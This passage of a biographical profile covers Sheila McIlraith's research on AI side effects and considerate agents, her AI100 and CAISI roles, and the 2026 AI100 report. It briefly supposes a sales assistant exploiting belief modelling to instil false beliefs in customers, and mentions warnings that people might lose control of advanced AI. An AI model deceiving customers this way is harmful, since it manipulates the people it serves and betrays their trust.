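- *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI* (2024): an application of considerate behaviour to people whose values differ.
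- *Auditing, Monitoring, and Intervention for Compliance of Advanced AI Systems* (2025): a paper on checking whether AI systems follow the rules and stepping in when they don't.

Toryn Klassen co-wrote all six, and Parand Alizadeh Alamdari co-wrote four.

The kitchen robot that sweeps the car keys into a drawer shows how a considerate program would differ from an ordinary one. Suppose the robot earns 10 points for sweeping everything into the drawer, which leaves the owner 8 points worse off, and 9 points for a slower tidy-up that doesn't harm the owner. An ordinary robot chooses the drawer. If the robot gives the owner's losses half the weight of its own reward, the drawer is worth only 6 points and it chooses the slower tidy-up. It doesn't need a rule about keys, but it does need a reasonable estimate of what the owner will want to do next, and someone has to choose the weight. If the weight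 is too low, the robot still uses the drawer, and if it is too high, the robot may leave the table uncleared to avoid getting in anyone's way.

Epistemic side effects are harder to spot because the physical result may be fine. Suppose the robot hangs the keys on a hook by the door. That is a sensible place, but the owner still believes they are on the table and wastes ten minutes looking there. An early version of this work won one of several AI Risk Analysis Awards at a 2022 workshop on machine learning safety.

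### Did the chair lead to the safety papers?

The chair probably didn't turn McIlraith towards safety, though it may well have paid for some of this research. CIFAR has appointed more than a hundred chairs, and most of them don't work mainly on safety, so holding one doesn't seem to lead researchers to safety work. She already had her team, having published in 2017 with Klassen and Rodrigo Toro Icarte, another author of *Be Considerate*. She also had other funding, including an extra grant in 2018 from Canada's science and engineering research council. Without the chair, the group might have written fewer of these papers or written them later.

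McIlraith has given a different explanation for her new interests. In the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *New report from AI100 Study Panel examines biggest promises*, she credited the mix of disciplines at AI100 and at the institute, a University of Toronto centre for research on technology and society. She said of working with people from other fields that "my eyes have opened to exploring new questions". She said this in 2021, the year of her first papers on side effects, but she didn't mention side effects. She was also helping to announce the project's results, and people tend to speak warmly of a project when they do that. Still, the dates fit her explanation, since she joined AI100's committee in 2018 and became a research lead at the institute in March 2020, both before the papers. If she was right, the service posts influenced her research at least as much as her research influenced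 her work in those posts.

Her older technical interests are another possible explanation, compatible with the first. She had worked on the indirect effects of actions and on planning with people's preferences, and could easily have gone from there to studying side effects without sitting on any committee.

### The AI2050 fellowship

In 2025 McIlraith became one of seven new senior fellows of AI2050, a programme run by Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation founded by Eric and Wendy Schmidt. The fellowship supports a project that extends the idea behind her first side-effects papers, which appeared four years earlier.

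The project is about "Purposeful Theory of Mind". According to Schmidt Sciences, McIlraith wants AI systems to be able to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to themselves and others, and to consider how their actions will affect other people's welfare and agency, meaning people's ability to act on their own goals. She also wants the systems to have an incentive to take these effects into account when choosing actions. A robot with these abilities would realise that the owner doesn't know about the hook, and would mention it.

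A program that models people's beliefs accurately can use that understanding to help them or to deceive them. A sales assistant that knows which false belief would make a customer buy could encourage that belief. Schmidt Sciences files the project under "Capabilities", which describes the work on modeling beliefs but not the work on giving programs an incentive to consider others. Whether the project makes AI safer depends on whether that concern for others works as well as the modeling.

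### From the AAAI panel to AI100

McIlraith's advisory work on the effects of AI began with AAAI's 2008–2009 panel on long-term AI futures. According to AI100, Eric Horvitz, then AAAI's president, concluded after the panel that its questions were too large for a single study. He proposed a century-long programme instead, and Stanford accepted it in 2014.

McIlraith joined the Standing Committee of the panel's successor in 2018, nine years after the panel finished. She became chair-elect in 2023 and chair in 2025. Serving on the panel may have helped her join the committee, since Horvitz would have known her from it, but by 2018 she had also run AAAI-18 and was an obvious person to ask.

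The committee's members rotate and come from fields including computer science, sociology, ethics and economics. One of their two main ways to influence a report is the list of standing questions, which every panel answers so that readers can compare one report with the next. The 2021 list had twelve questions, including one on the most pressing dangers of AI and one on how governments should act to make sure that people develop and use it responsibly. Answering those two requires a panel to cover more than technical progress.

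McIlraith was on the committee when the 2021 panel answered these questions, and she said at the time that AI100 would be able to reuse and modify them. They are probably the most lasting contribution to safety she has helped make at AI100, although she was one of several members and may not have suggested either question. As chair, she had limited freedom to change the list because the study is meant to compare answers over time, and rewriting the questions would spoil the comparison. The 2026 panel again answered twelve questions.

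The committee also has influence through choosing the panel, and it can commission work on particular themes. Before the 2021 report it commissioned two workshops, one on predicting human behaviour with AI and one on AI in caring for people. Michael Wooldridge of Oxford, best known for research on systems of interacting AI agents, chaired the panel for the 2026 report. His research is close to McIlraith's, and perhaps she favoured him for that reason. But he has also written popular books on AI and chaired large scientific meetings, so a committee under someone else could easily have picked him.

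### The 2026 report

The panel published *AI Goes Mainstream: The Scaling Era and the Rise of Generative AI* on 10 November 2026. It had twelve members, five fewer than in 2021. Constantin (2026), in *Stanford AI100 report*, lists Peter Norvig, Toby Walsh and Sara Hooker among them. Winter (2026), in *AI100 Longitudinal Study Examines How AI Has Evolved, Entered the Mainstream*, also names three researchers based in Germany: Lucie Flek, Iryna Gurevych and Iyad Rahwan. Walsh had also been on the 2021 panel. McIlraith's committee commissioned the report, and the panel was responsible for its findings.

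*AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream* (Smith, 2026) reproduces the panel's twelve main takeaways, about half of which concern safety or governance. On cybersecurity, the panel distinguishes people who misuse AI from powerful systems that might themselves cause harm. It also finds that military AI, once speculative, is now used in active conflicts, and that people can no longer assume a photograph or recording is genuine. The broadest takeaway on safety is that risks that once looked like science fiction are beginning to appear, while older ethical concerns need more attention. AAAI had set up its 2008 panel to consider such long-term possibilities.

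The panel describes the rules for AI as fragmented, with little agreement between countries, and says governments increasingly treat AI as a matter of national security. A few American and Chinese organisations develop most of the leading systems. Billions of people feel the effects, but the public has had little say. According to Stanford HAI's *AI100* (2026), the *Financial Times* reported the panel's view that society should treat the deployment of AI as a collective choice rather than as inevitable.

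These takeaways describe problems without recommending solutions. A minister who read only the list would learn that international governance is weak, but not whether to push for a treaty, a regulator or stricter tests. This limits what the list alone could change, though it might help someone who already wants a treaty argue for one.

The takeaway about scaling, the practice of building AI with ever more data and computing power, drew the most press attention. The panel credits scaling with the main advances of the past five years, but thinks it is running short of good new data and becoming too expensive. The panel expects further progress from other methods, such as better algorithms, smaller models and giving models more time to reason, and warns that the next five years could be as surprising as the last five. It also warns that the report will already be out of date when people read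 it. Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026), which introduces a separate annual survey, reports that AI's capabilities are advancing quickly and that people's ability to measure and manage them is not keeping up.

Experts on these panels have been wrong about scaling before. At a Stanford seminar on 18 November, Wooldridge revisited the 2021 panel's predictions and asked why people in the field had underestimated how far scaling would go. Their mistake is a good reason to be careful with the 2026 panel's forecasts too. Finding such mistakes is one advantage of a study that has to review its earlier answers.

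AI100 was paying more attention to risk before McIlraith became chair. Gillian Hadfield, a member of the 2021 panel and then director of the Schwartz Reisman Institute, said that the first report, in 2016, had treated risks only briefly and that the 2021 report showed much greater concern. McIlraith was on the committee by then, but she was one of several members, and public worry about AI was also growing. A panel writing in 2026 could be expected to put risk near the centre of its report.

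### The Canadian AI Safety Institute and the Schwartz Reisman Institute

In 2025, McIlraith joined the research council of the Canadian AI Safety Institute (CAISI), which exists to study AI safety. The federal government announced CAISI in November 2024 with C$50 million over five years. CIFAR runs the institute's research led by independent researchers, and the National Research Council, a government research agency, runs projects on government priorities.

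The research council advises only CIFAR, so its advice covers at most a share of the C$50 million. A member could still make a difference at this scale. If CIFAR were choosing between a call for projects on deepfakes and one on AI agents that cause side effects, an adviser who had spent four years on the second subject could explain what a modest grant might achieve. Nothing published shows what McIlraith has advised. She also depends on CIFAR for her own chair. Holding both roles isn't improper, since a small country has few experts to ask, but she has a reason to step aside if a decision would benefit her own group.

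Her posts at the Schwartz Reisman Institute are more about bringing people together. She became an associate director there in July 2021, in addition to her role as research lead. The institute connects computer scientists with lawyers, philosophers and social scientists, and an associate director can influence which of them meet and what they work on.

McIlraith's teaching offers clearer evidence of her initiative. She started and co-leads the university's Embedded Ethics Education Initiative, which puts short ethics lessons into ordinary computer science courses. The lessons are only partly about AI safety. One covers contact tracing in a pandemic, where an app that records more about people's movements may stop more infections but intrudes further on their privacy. She and her colleagues have also tested whether the lessons work, in a series of papers from 2022 to 2024 that includes one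 on effects beyond the classroom.

### Two articles from 2024

McIlraith stated her views on AI risk most publicly in two short articles from 2024. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, in *Science*, had 25 authors, led by Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton. They warned that advanced AI could cause large-scale social harm and that people might permanently lose control of it. They called on governments to prepare for fast progress, and on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use.

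None of her posts clearly led to her role in this article. Her co-authors included Hadfield, as well as Bengio and Jeff Clune, who also held CIFAR chairs, and any of them might have suggested her. But she had been publishing on AI safety for two years when the first version came out in 2023, which would have been reason enough to invite her. She was listed sixteenth among the authors, so she may have had little to do with the drafting. Even so, by signing it she endorsed specific demands about money and regulation, which helping to select papers for AAAI-18 had not required her to do.

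The connection is much closer for the second article, *Now, Later, and Lasting: Ten Priorities for AI Research, Policy, and Practice*, which McIlraith wrote with Horvitz, Vincent Conitzer and Peter Stone for *Communications of the ACM*. The four presented their recommendations as the founder and leaders of AI100. McIlraith was then its chair-elect, and without that post she would probably not have been a co-author. The article also let her say what she thinks people should do about AI, which the Standing Committee leaves to the panel in AI100's own reports.
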